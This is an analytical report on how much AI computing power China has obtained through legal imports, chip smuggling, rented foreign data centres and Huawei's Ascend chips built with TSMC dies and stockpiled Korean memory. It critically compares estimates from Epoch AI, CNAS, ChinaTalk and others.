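The last step is to divide by the share of all smuggling that investigators have found. If they have found a quarter of it, the total is four times what they found. Epoch AI's median estimate of this share is about 25 percent. It gives the 90 percent range as 10 to 80 percent in one place and 10 to 60 percent in another.

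| Share of smuggling found | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

The same evidence thus supports totals that differ by a factor of eight. Epoch AI itself uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range. It gives a median of about 530,000 H100e for the export side, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The rough calculation gives similar results, so the detection rate seems to account for most of the uncertainty.

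There is little direct evidence about the rate at which chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on research into other offences, which found detection rates of about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than many illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. But nobody has audited a random sample of Nvidia's chips, as tax authorities can do with taxpayers to estimate how much evasion they miss. CNAS has proposed software that would let owners prove their chips are outside China, which could eventually provide such data.

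The rate could be lower or higher than 25 percent. BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement, while smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, according to CNAS. An agency with that budget could easily miss a lot of smuggling. But a scheme involving billions of dollars is harder to hide than one involving a few dozen chips. If investigators tend to find the largest schemes, they may have found much more than a quarter of the smuggled computing power even if they have missed most of the smugglers.

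If the detection rate is fixed at 25 percent, each newly discovered chip adds four to the estimated total. But the new case may be part of the undiscovered smuggling that the estimate already included, in which case the detection rate should rise and the total should stay about the same. Sensible analysts would probably raise both the detection rate and the total somewhat, but the evidence isn't enough to determine how much to raise each.

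Epoch AI writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000 H100e, which seems somewhat too confident. Its final range implies about a 5 percent chance that the total is below 290,000, and the export-side range alone implies a considerably higher chance.

### Counting from the Chinese market

Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, largely following an earlier CNAS model. The 90 percent range for the number of vendors is 38 to 150 for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. The 2025 range is wider because journalists published fewer counts that year.

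Sales per vendor are much less certain, with a 95 percent range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI allows for larger volumes during the H20 ban of April to July 2025, when, according to the Financial Times, a single reseller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips.

If 75 vendors each sold 1,500 chips in 2024, their sales would total 112,500 chips. Both inputs are near the middle of their ranges in proportional terms. Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle a median of 82 percent of smuggled chips, because some buyers arrange their own imports. Dividing by 0.82 raises the total to about 137,000. Vendor sales would be fewer than 8,000 chips if 38 vendors sold 204 each, and 1.8 million if 150 vendors sold 12,000 each. Such extreme combinations are unlikely, but the vendor counts alone leave the total very uncertain.

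The method could also overcount. If vendors sell to one another, the same chip may appear in two or three vendors' sales figures. Many of these figures come from the vendors themselves, who have a reason to exaggerate their sales to a potential customer.

For 2024 and 2025 together, this approach gives a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90 percent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is so high because the approach multiplies the number of vendors by the sales per vendor, and both could be high.

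### Combining the two counts

Every smuggled chip must both leave lawful supply and reach a buyer in China, so the two methods should give the same total. Epoch AI's headline estimate of 660,000 H100e is an average of their results, with more weight on the export side because indictments give specific quantities.

This is closer to the 700,000 from the market side, even though that side has less weight, because both methods usually produce moderate totals but occasionally very large ones. A very large value on either side pulls up the average, and this happens often enough to raise the median. For example, when one simulation produces 500,000 and the other 2 million, their plain average is 1.25 million.

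Averaging also narrows the range. The combined lower end of 290,000 H100e is above the lower ends of both methods, 180,000 and 230,000. That is reasonable if the methods' errors are unrelated, since an overestimate from one will often offset an underestimate from the other. But the errors are probably related to some extent. Five of the smaller cases appear in Epoch AI's evidence for both methods. The $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times found may also include servers from the Supermicro case, because the newspaper described Supermicro's products as popular on the black market. For a reader who doubts that the methods are independent, their separate ranges, which together run from 180,000 to 2.3 million H100e, deserve more weight.

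### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two earlier estimates are lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS's median estimate was about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. In April 2026, a few weeks before Epoch AI published its estimate, ChinaTalk estimated the total through 2025.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total in H100e (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | about 140,000 | not covered | not covered |
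| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates share sources and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its ranges for sales per vendor and for the number of vendors in 2024 from CNAS. All three rely on the same 2024 newspaper investigations, and both later estimates also use the Financial Times report and the Supermicro indictment. If CNAS's assumptions about vendors are wrong, the error carries over into the other two estimates. The export side of Epoch AI's estimate is the most independent part, but it depends on the guess about detection.

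A single discovery can change estimates of smuggling considerably. After the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk raised its lower bound on smuggling, and its median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk's total for both years has two smaller problems. It counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e, although CNAS assumed that about a third were the much slower A100s. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to about 103,000 H100e, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to roughly 415,000. ChinaTalk also appears to have calculated its range by adding the two years' low ends together and doing the same with the high ends. That makes the range too wide, unless an estimate that is too low for one year must also be too low for the other.

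Epoch AI's total is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47 percent higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The evidence for a large Blackwell share is reasonably good. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after and widely available restricted chip in China in mid-2025, and the Supermicro indictment describes shipments of B200s from April of that year.

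Even by the lower estimate, China obtained about as much computing power through smuggling as through legal purchases of foreign chips. ChinaTalk calls this strange but offers a plausible explanation. Legal purchases began when demand was still low, and most of the later ones were slow H20s, whereas smugglers had a strong incentive to bring in the fastest chips available.

### Malaysian trade records

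Customs records offer a check that does not depend on indictments or on what brokers tell journalists. Each legal shipment should appear as an export in one country's records and as an import in the other's. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

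Smuggling would produce a gap like this. Smugglers have a strong reason to hide exports from the Malaysian authorities but much less reason to hide the imports from the Chinese authorities, since China has generally not treated American export controls as binding on its own companies.

The gap could have other causes. An importing country often records where a product was made, while the exporting country may record only the next stop. If a server made in Malaysia reached China through Hong Kong, China could record it as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia could record it as an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia is a major centre of AI server production, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025), so this may explain some of the gap. Freight and insurance, which many countries include in the value of imports but not exports, usually add only a few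 percent.

In Epoch AI's case list, the Supermicro servers cost about $18,000 per H100e and the Megaspeed chips about $15,000. If the missing $3.2 billion was all spent on similar hardware at those prices, it would represent about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. That is less than a third of Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000, so for that estimate to be right, more than 400,000 H100e would have had to come by other routes or under false descriptions. The trade records therefore make large-scale smuggling more believable, but they fit a total of 300,000 H100e about as well as one of 660,000.

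Malaysia has been trying to stop the smuggling, and since July 2025 it has required a permit to export, transship or transit advanced American AI chips. In October 2026 the authorities announced that they had intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers falsely declared as electrical components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The shipment was worth about 0.4 percent of the gap in the trade records. The following month a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

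The estimates stop at the end of 2025, and it is hard to tell whether smuggling has grown since. Epoch AI thought the break-up of several large operations might reduce it. But few legal H200s have arrived to replace smuggled chips, and mainland sellers were still offering banned Blackwell servers in late October 2026.

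## How much computing power China has in total

Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power around the end of 2025, according to the most complete public count. About 1.8 million of that was inside China, and they rented the rest abroad. ChinaTalk, which published the count in April 2026, is confident only that the count is the right order of magnitude.

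### ChinaTalk's count

The count adds up four channels.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | about 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Computing power rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

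Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese companies. The next largest supplier, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, accounts for about 70,000. The total is probably a little low because the figures for several smaller companies stop in mid-2025. But it also assumes that the chips run at their advertised speeds, and ChinaTalk doubts that they always do.

The range for the total, like ChinaTalk's smuggling range, is probably too wide because its low end is the sum of all the low estimates and its high end is the sum of all the high estimates. If the errors in the four channels are unrelated, a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.1 million would be more appropriate.

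### Computing power rented abroad

Rented computing power is the largest item and the least certain. Nvidia's accounts and customs records partly show where physical chips go, but a rental appears only in a private contract between a cloud company and its customer. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say. The US government may not have known either. In August 2026, BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

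ChinaTalk started with clusters described in news reports and tender documents. The largest is one that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, with the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk gave each project a range of possible sizes, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. There is little evidence for that multiplier, as with the detection rate in the smuggling estimates.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing chips sold to China and to companies that don't rent them out leaves about 16 million. American AI developers use about 5 million of those, and further deductions leave about 9 million that anyone could rent. Chinese companies would have to rent nearly all of these to reach the upper bound.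 The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound if those reports are accurate.

*U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a December 2026 report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, which estimates that about 13 percent of the computing power China accesses remotely is in American data centres. Most of that is ByteDance renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. At 2.5 H100e each, those chips come to 150,000 H100e, which implies that China rents at least 1.15 million H100e worldwide. But the center's range for ByteDance's American rentals is 10,000 to 200,000 chips, so this only weakly supports ChinaTalk's figure.

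Rogelberg also cites a forecast by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that Chinese spending on computing power in American data centres will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with 60,000 chips, because the hardware would be worth about $2.7 billion at the roughly $18,000 per H100e that servers cost in the Supermicro case. The forecast may include spending on American companies' data centres in other countries.

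A single deal can quickly change the total. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips provide about 37,500 H100e. SemiAnalysis expected ByteDance and Oracle's largest joint cluster in Southeast Asia to reach perhaps 250,000 B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, by the summer of 2026. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, like the B200, the cluster would provide more than 600,000 H100e, about as much as King's lower bound for all Chinese rentals.

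### The legal status of renting

American companies could rent computing power to Chinese customers because BIS did not consider it an export. When a customer in Beijing logs in to a server in Malaysia, no chip crosses a border. BIS took this position in a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

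The rule of 19 November 2026 closes much of this route by controlling the chips that go into foreign data centres. Its threshold, about 760 H100s for Chinese customers, is far smaller than the clusters described above. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that work as a unified whole count as one, so operators cannot easily avoid the threshold by spreading customers across several sites. The rule also applies if an operator bought chips for other customers and later decides to rent them to Chinese ones.

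Existing rentals may continue for now, but data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. After that, those without one will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would punish them mainly by cutting off their supply of new chips. This is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation. A company that has already filled its data centre might take the risk, particularly as Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

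International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) described some Chinese companies rushing to book foreign capacity a week before the rule took effect. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill against remote access by then. Like the H20 orders of early 2025, these bookings may overstate normal demand.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent Blackwell chips there. Rogelberg cites the Carnegie Endowment's suggestion that Chinese companies have mostly avoided this option because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily on American soil. If the rule works abroad, some companies may decide to take the risk.

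The totals could miss chips that Chinese companies own abroad. BIS had moved its 2023 licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad into a broader rule that the Trump administration chose not to enforce, and some exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did on 31 May, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported a claim that Chinese subsidiaries had by then acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. ChinaTalk's figure for rented computing includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad, so it may already cover some of these chips. Any others would raise the total.

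### Whether rented chips can train models

ChinaTalk argued that Chinese companies probably cannot use chips rented abroad for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over a distance. A reader commented that latency should not prevent training abroad, which seems right.

Training needs fast connections within a cluster, but the distance between the cluster and its users matters much less. Engineers in Beijing can copy their data to Johor, start a training run that lasts for weeks, and download the finished model. A signal takes at least 45 milliseconds to make the round trip of about 9,000 kilometres, which hardly matters for training. The Chinese government's 2022 "East Data, West Compute" plan relies on the same fact. It sends model training to distant western provinces where electricity is cheap, according to *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026), an essay on American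 power shortages and Chinese chip shortages.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest large language models. Latency would be an obstacle to spreading one training run over rented chips in several countries, but a single large cluster avoids that problem.

The same reader thought restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad were a bigger barrier. These could prevent a company from training in Malaysia on its users' conversations, or from running some Chinese services there, but should matter less for training on public text and code.

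### The demand-side estimate

Writing for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimated China's computing power by working out how many chips its AI services would need. The calculation has five steps.

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips busy with inference at any moment | sum of estimated workloads | 237,000 |
| Inference chips installed | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips set aside for training | 298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
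| Total installed | inference plus training | about 558,000 |
| All chips, including those in reserve or transit | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The inference figure is based partly on comparisons with the United States. Corvino estimated that Chinese companies use AI through software connections at about 40 percent of the American level, which would take 50,000 H100e, the largest item in the figure. About 300 million people who use AI only occasionally would together need only 1,000 H100e. Corvino was least sure about the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses, because there is little public evidence of them.

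For training, Corvino started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised the figure by half, suspecting that Chinese developers understate their computing use. The total also includes several large training runs a year at each of the five biggest companies, failed experiments, and work by smaller developers. Corvino assumed that training clusters run for about four months a year at 80 percent of capacity, which gives 2,336 hours per chip.

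The last step matters most because it multiplies the earlier result by five. Corvino based the 20 percent figure on conversations and other people's estimates, with a plausible range of 10 to 30 percent. Varying only this figure across that range gives totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e.

This step also seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20 percent as the share of China's chips that are working at a given moment. But the 558,000 chips include many idle ones, because the earlier steps already allowed for quiet hours and gaps between training runs. The working chips are 237,000 for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published total.

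The agreement between the two estimates is therefore much weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. ChinaTalk says the two authors worked independently and compared results only at the end, and there is no reason to doubt this. But either could have reached a very different total with equally reasonable assumptions, and Corvino acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Together, the estimates make a total of 300,000 or 20 million H100e unlikely, but they don't make 2.8 million much more likely than 2 million.

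Another ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 800,000 H100e if the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs half as fast. The higher number is close to ChinaTalk's count for chips inside China, but this is only a rough check because it is unclear which type of arithmetic the figure refers to or how officials collected the data.

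### China's share of the world's computing power

Published estimates of China's share of AI computing power range from about 5 to 14 percent, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure. It estimates that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, measured by computing power. This estimate includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, and excludes smuggled and rented ones.

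Adding ChinaTalk's channels one at a time, and dividing by the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide, reproduces most of the published figures.

| What the total includes | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| plus chips from other Chinese companies | 1.37 million | 7% |
| plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| plus computing power rented abroad | 2.85 million | 14% |

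The first row is slightly above Epoch AI's figure, possibly because ChinaTalk includes A100s bought before 2022. The third is close to a newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips ended up. It estimates that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States. Customs records can include some smuggled chips, as the Malaysian trade gap suggests, but they don't show computing power rented abroad, because a chip in Johor counts as Malaysian whoever uses it.

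Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also fits this pattern. Epoch AI describes the 660,000 H100e it estimates were smuggled as roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million, excluding rentals. ChinaTalk's equivalent figure is 1.82 million.

The choice of base also affects how important renting seems. ChinaTalk counts 1.03 million H100e of rented computing power, which adds 56 percent to its count of chips inside China. King writes that about the same amount would add at least 80 percent, presumably because King's base excludes smuggled chips.

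China is far behind the United States by any of these measures. Google alone owns about 5 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's highest estimate for all of China, including rentals. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry.

### The forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling study, forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s in 2026, not counting rentals, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60 percent of this to be legally imported H200s and 25 percent to be Huawei Ascend chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad through intermediaries.

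At 2.5 H100e per B300, the forecast comes to about 800,000 H100e, including 480,000 H200s. By November, Beijing had let in perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 H200s, around a tenth of the number forecast. Even if everything else arrived as Grunewald expected, China would have acquired only about 350,000 to 370,000 H100e, just below the bottom of his range.

The forecast was much better as a prediction of what the United States would allow and Nvidia would supply. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong are more than Grunewald expected China to import all year. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so by that definition the forecast was arguably too low, although far fewer chips than it predicted reached the mainland companies that need them.

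Grunewald's figure for Huawei looks low. It is a quarter of 800,000 H100e, or 200,000, while ChinaTalk's count implies that Huawei added an average of about 350,000 a year in 2024 and 2025. He expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit how many Ascends Huawei could assemble. If Huawei assembled more than he expected, its chips would replace some of the missing H200s.

### Scattered, idle and worn-out chips

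The national total does not show how large a model any one company can train, because the 2.8 million H100e are owned or used by many competing companies, universities and government bodies. Smuggled chips often arrived in batches of a few hundred, and the rented chips are in several countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

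However, a country does not need a large total to train one large model. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that China has enough chips to match a leading American training run, which uses about 100,000 chips. That would be a small part of China's total, but a developer would have to gather enough good chips in one place. The paper predicts that this will become harder, because a single leading model could need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue.

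Because some chips are idle, the total is a poor measure of how much computing China actually does. New chips may sit unused for months until buildings, power or networking are ready, and companies keep some in reserve for busy periods. If Corvino's 20 percent is roughly right, China could use considerably more AI without buying more chips. Idle chips also make Corvino's method unreliable for forecasting. If inference grew fivefold and the share of chips in use stayed the same, the method implies that China would have 11 million H100e by the end of 2026, far more than Grunewald's forecast would allow. Companies would more likely use their idle chips or ration their services.

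Wear has probably mattered less so far, because China acquired most of its computing power after 2023. The oldest large group of chips, the A100s it bought before October 2022, contributes only 62,000 H100e. If all of them had stopped working, the total would be about 2 percent lower.

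## Foreign dies and memory inside Huawei's chips

Huawei probably made about 1.3 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025. TSMC seems to have made most of the logic dies in them, and nearly all of the memory came from South Korea. An intermediary obtained the dies for Huawei in breach of US export controls, and Chinese companies bought much of the memory in the weeks before a US ban. The US government's figure for Huawei's 2025 output is far lower than the leading outside estimates, possibly because officials left out chips with TSMC dies.

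### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 but regained it through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company that bought dies from TSMC without disclosing that it would pass them on to Huawei. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the purchases at about $500 million. A later SemiAnalysis study, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), counts more than 2.9 million dies. Together, the two figures imply a price of about $170 per die. An Ascend 910B contains one of these dies and a 910C two.

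The count may be too high. Government officials interviewed for CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, gave a figure of more than 2 million. Both figures could be right if "more than 2 million" was a cautious minimum, but they lead to different conclusions about how much Huawei depended on SMIC.

SMIC would have struggled to supply so many dies. CSIS estimates that a wafer has room for about 80 dies, and an industry source said that only about 16 of those on an SMIC wafer had no harmful defects. At that yield, 2.9 million good dies would take about 180,000 wafers. SMIC was making about 20,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre process, so Huawei would have needed the entire line for about nine months. Huawei also needed SMIC to make its phone chips.

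The arrangement came to light in October 2024. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die in a 910B, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). That month TSMC told the American and Taiwanese authorities that a chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted company (Taiwan News). TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the US government later sanctioned Sophgo. TSMC maintains that it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, which is true of direct sales.

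It is less clear whether TSMC paid a penalty. TVBS News' *TSMC faces possible US$1B fine over Huawei chip links* (2025) covered reports that the United States might fine it $1 billion. Some later accounts, including Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, treat the fine as already imposed, but the April 2025 Reuters story said only that TSMC could face one.

To prevent a repeat, the US government in January 2025 limited advanced orders at foundries largely to approved chip designers. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed Huawei was still using shell companies to get data-centre processors and networking chips from TSMC, though they did not publish direct proof. If they were right, this also left SMIC with more capacity to make Ascend dies.

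The BIS rule of November 2026 deals more directly with what Sophgo did by barring foundries from relying on a customer's own specifications to judge how powerful a design is. TSMC has reportedly responded by pausing shipments to Chinese designers, even for chips on its decade-old 16- and 14-nanometre processes (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

### What the teardowns found

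TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C, for which it had examined several samples. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TSMC had made the logic dies and that the memory was HBM2E, an older type, from Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another.

All three suppliers said they followed the rules. TSMC said the die looked like the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and that it had stopped making and shipping that chip. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions. Samsung said it had no business relationships with the companies named in the regulations. These statements are consistent with the teardown, since intermediaries could have bought the memory, just as Sophgo bought the dies. It is unclear when or how the memory reached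 Huawei.

In April 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained both 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one had TSMC dies. This is somewhat stronger evidence than a single teardown. If half of all Ascends had contained SMIC dies, the chance of finding only TSMC dies in five random samples would be about 3 percent. But the samples were not random, and most of them probably came from early production, before SMIC had increased its output, so these few samples cannot establish what share of all 910Cs contained TSMC dies.

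McGuire suggests that TSMC may have made the dies for the vast majority, or even all, of the 910Bs and 910Cs. McGuire argues that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, has less processing power than the 910C, which would be odd if SMIC could already make 910C dies in large numbers. John Moolenaar similarly wrote in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) that the available evidence suggested the 910C was made in Taiwan and South Korea.

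This is possible given the known quantities. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs.

| | Dies in finished chips |
|---|---|
| 2024, if all were 910Bs | 507,000 |
| 2024, if almost half were 910Cs | 760,000 |
| 2025 | 1.46 million |
| Both years | 2.0 to 2.2 million |
| Both years, if 80% of packages worked | 2.5 to 2.8 million |

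A stock of 2.9 million dies could therefore have supplied every Ascend of both years without SMIC. But Patel and colleagues think SMIC supplied some of the dies. They include SMIC's dies in their output figures and expected the TSMC stock to last until about mid-2026. If TSMC made only slightly more than 2 million dies, SMIC must have supplied several hundred thousand, and TSMC would still have made roughly three quarters of the total.

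### Thirteen million stacks of memory

Huawei depended even more on foreign suppliers for memory than for dies. SMIC could make some Ascend dies, but CXMT had shipped very little HBM by September 2025.

Chinese buyers had months of warning that the HBM supply would end. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the United States planned to restrict HBM sales to all of China. BIS announced the rule on 2 December and gave companies until 31 December to comply fully. CSIS criticized this approach for giving up the element of surprise.

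Samsung had a lot of memory to sell because it had struggled to get its HBM accepted for Western AI chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that it supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million in the four weeks between the announcement and the deadline. They say Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. Other suppliers and channels bring the total to 13 million stacks.

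Seven million stacks is about a year's supply for Huawei at its 2025 rate of production, so Samsung was presumably selling off its inventory. Some of the shipments may have left earlier in the quarter, but that would not change the size of the stockpile. The total of 13 million stacks has little independent support. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had enough HBM, mostly from Samsung, for at least a year of planned production, which is consistent with 13 million stacks but also with a much smaller number.

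Patel and colleagues write that the December rule applied to memory more advanced than HBM2E, while Bloomberg says it applied to HBM2 and everything newer. Bloomberg's version better explains the rush, because much of the stockpile was HBM2E and buyers would have had little reason to hurry if they could keep buying it.

A 910C needs eight stacks of 16 gigabytes, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. Huawei could not have made that many, because other Chinese companies took some of the memory and some packages fail. Epoch AI accounts for both in its estimate of how many stacks remained at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks and had used some of them in about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs.

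| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 13 million × 80% | 10.4 million stacks |
| Stacks in finished 910Bs | 300,000 × 4 | 1.2 million |
| Stacks in finished 910Cs | 610,000 × 8 | 4.9 million |
| Stacks used, with failed packages | 6.1 million ÷ 80% | 7.6 million |
| Stacks left for 2026 | 10.4 million − 7.6 million | 2.8 million |
| 910Cs that these could supply | 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 80% | 280,000 |

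The result is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range of values.

| Assumption | 910Cs left for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's inputs | 280,000 |
| Huawei got 90% of the stacks | 410,000 |
| Huawei got 70% of the stacks | 150,000 |
| 75% of packages work, as CSIS's sources said | 215,000 |
| All Ascends made in 2024 and 2025 used the stockpile | about 60,000 |

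The last row uses Patel and colleagues' output figures and treats all the 2024 chips as 910Bs. Epoch AI subtracts only the chips made from late 2024 onwards, because it assumes Chinese companies stockpiled the 13 million stacks in the last months of that year. Patel and colleagues describe the 13 million as the total China had procured. If that total includes memory Huawei had already used by autumn 2024, much less was left. This may be why Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI has Huawei using it into 2026.

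Huawei would probably have run out of memory before logic dies. The 2.9 million TSMC dies needed 11.6 million HBM stacks, more than the 10.4 million that Huawei is supposed to have received, and SMIC was still producing more dies. China's requests in trade talks also suggest that memory was the tighter constraint. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography tools.

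### The CoAsia and Faraday allegation

In April 2025 Patel and colleagues alleged that Samsung memory was still reaching China after the ban, through CoAsia Electronics and Faraday. CoAsia is Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, and Faraday designs chips for other companies.

Patel and colleagues allege that CoAsia sold HBM2E to Faraday, which had a packaging company mount it beside a cheap 16-nanometre logic die. The December 2024 rule still allowed exports of chips that contained HBM if their processors were slow enough. Faraday could therefore ship the package to China, where the buyer could melt the solder, remove the memory and throw away the rest. Patel and colleagues suspect that the makers used weak, low-temperature solder to make the memory easier to remove. They also describe the shipments as technically allowed, so these may not legally count as smuggling.

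The main published evidence is that CoAsia's revenue rose steeply just after the ban took effect. That is suggestive, but a distributor's revenue can also rise because prices go up or it wins a large order for something else. Monthly revenue does not show where the memory ended up or whether anyone removed it from the packages. By September 2025 revenue had returned to normal, and Patel and colleagues believed the flow had stopped because they had exposed it.

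Epoch AI uses this revenue to estimate how much memory was smuggled, and calls the estimate "highly uncertain and speculative". It assumes that all revenue above the two companies' normal level came from restricted HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte, and that 80 percent of this memory went to Huawei. It concludes that smuggled memory let Huawei save enough of its stockpile in 2025 for another 150,000 chips, which would raise the number of 910Cs Huawei could make in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000.

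Those 150,000 chips correspond to about 30 million gigabytes of smuggled memory, including the share for other companies and the losses in packaging. At $15 per gigabyte, that is about $450 million of suspicious revenue. If the real price was $30, the amount of smuggled memory would be half as large, and if the extra revenue came from legitimate sales, it would be zero.

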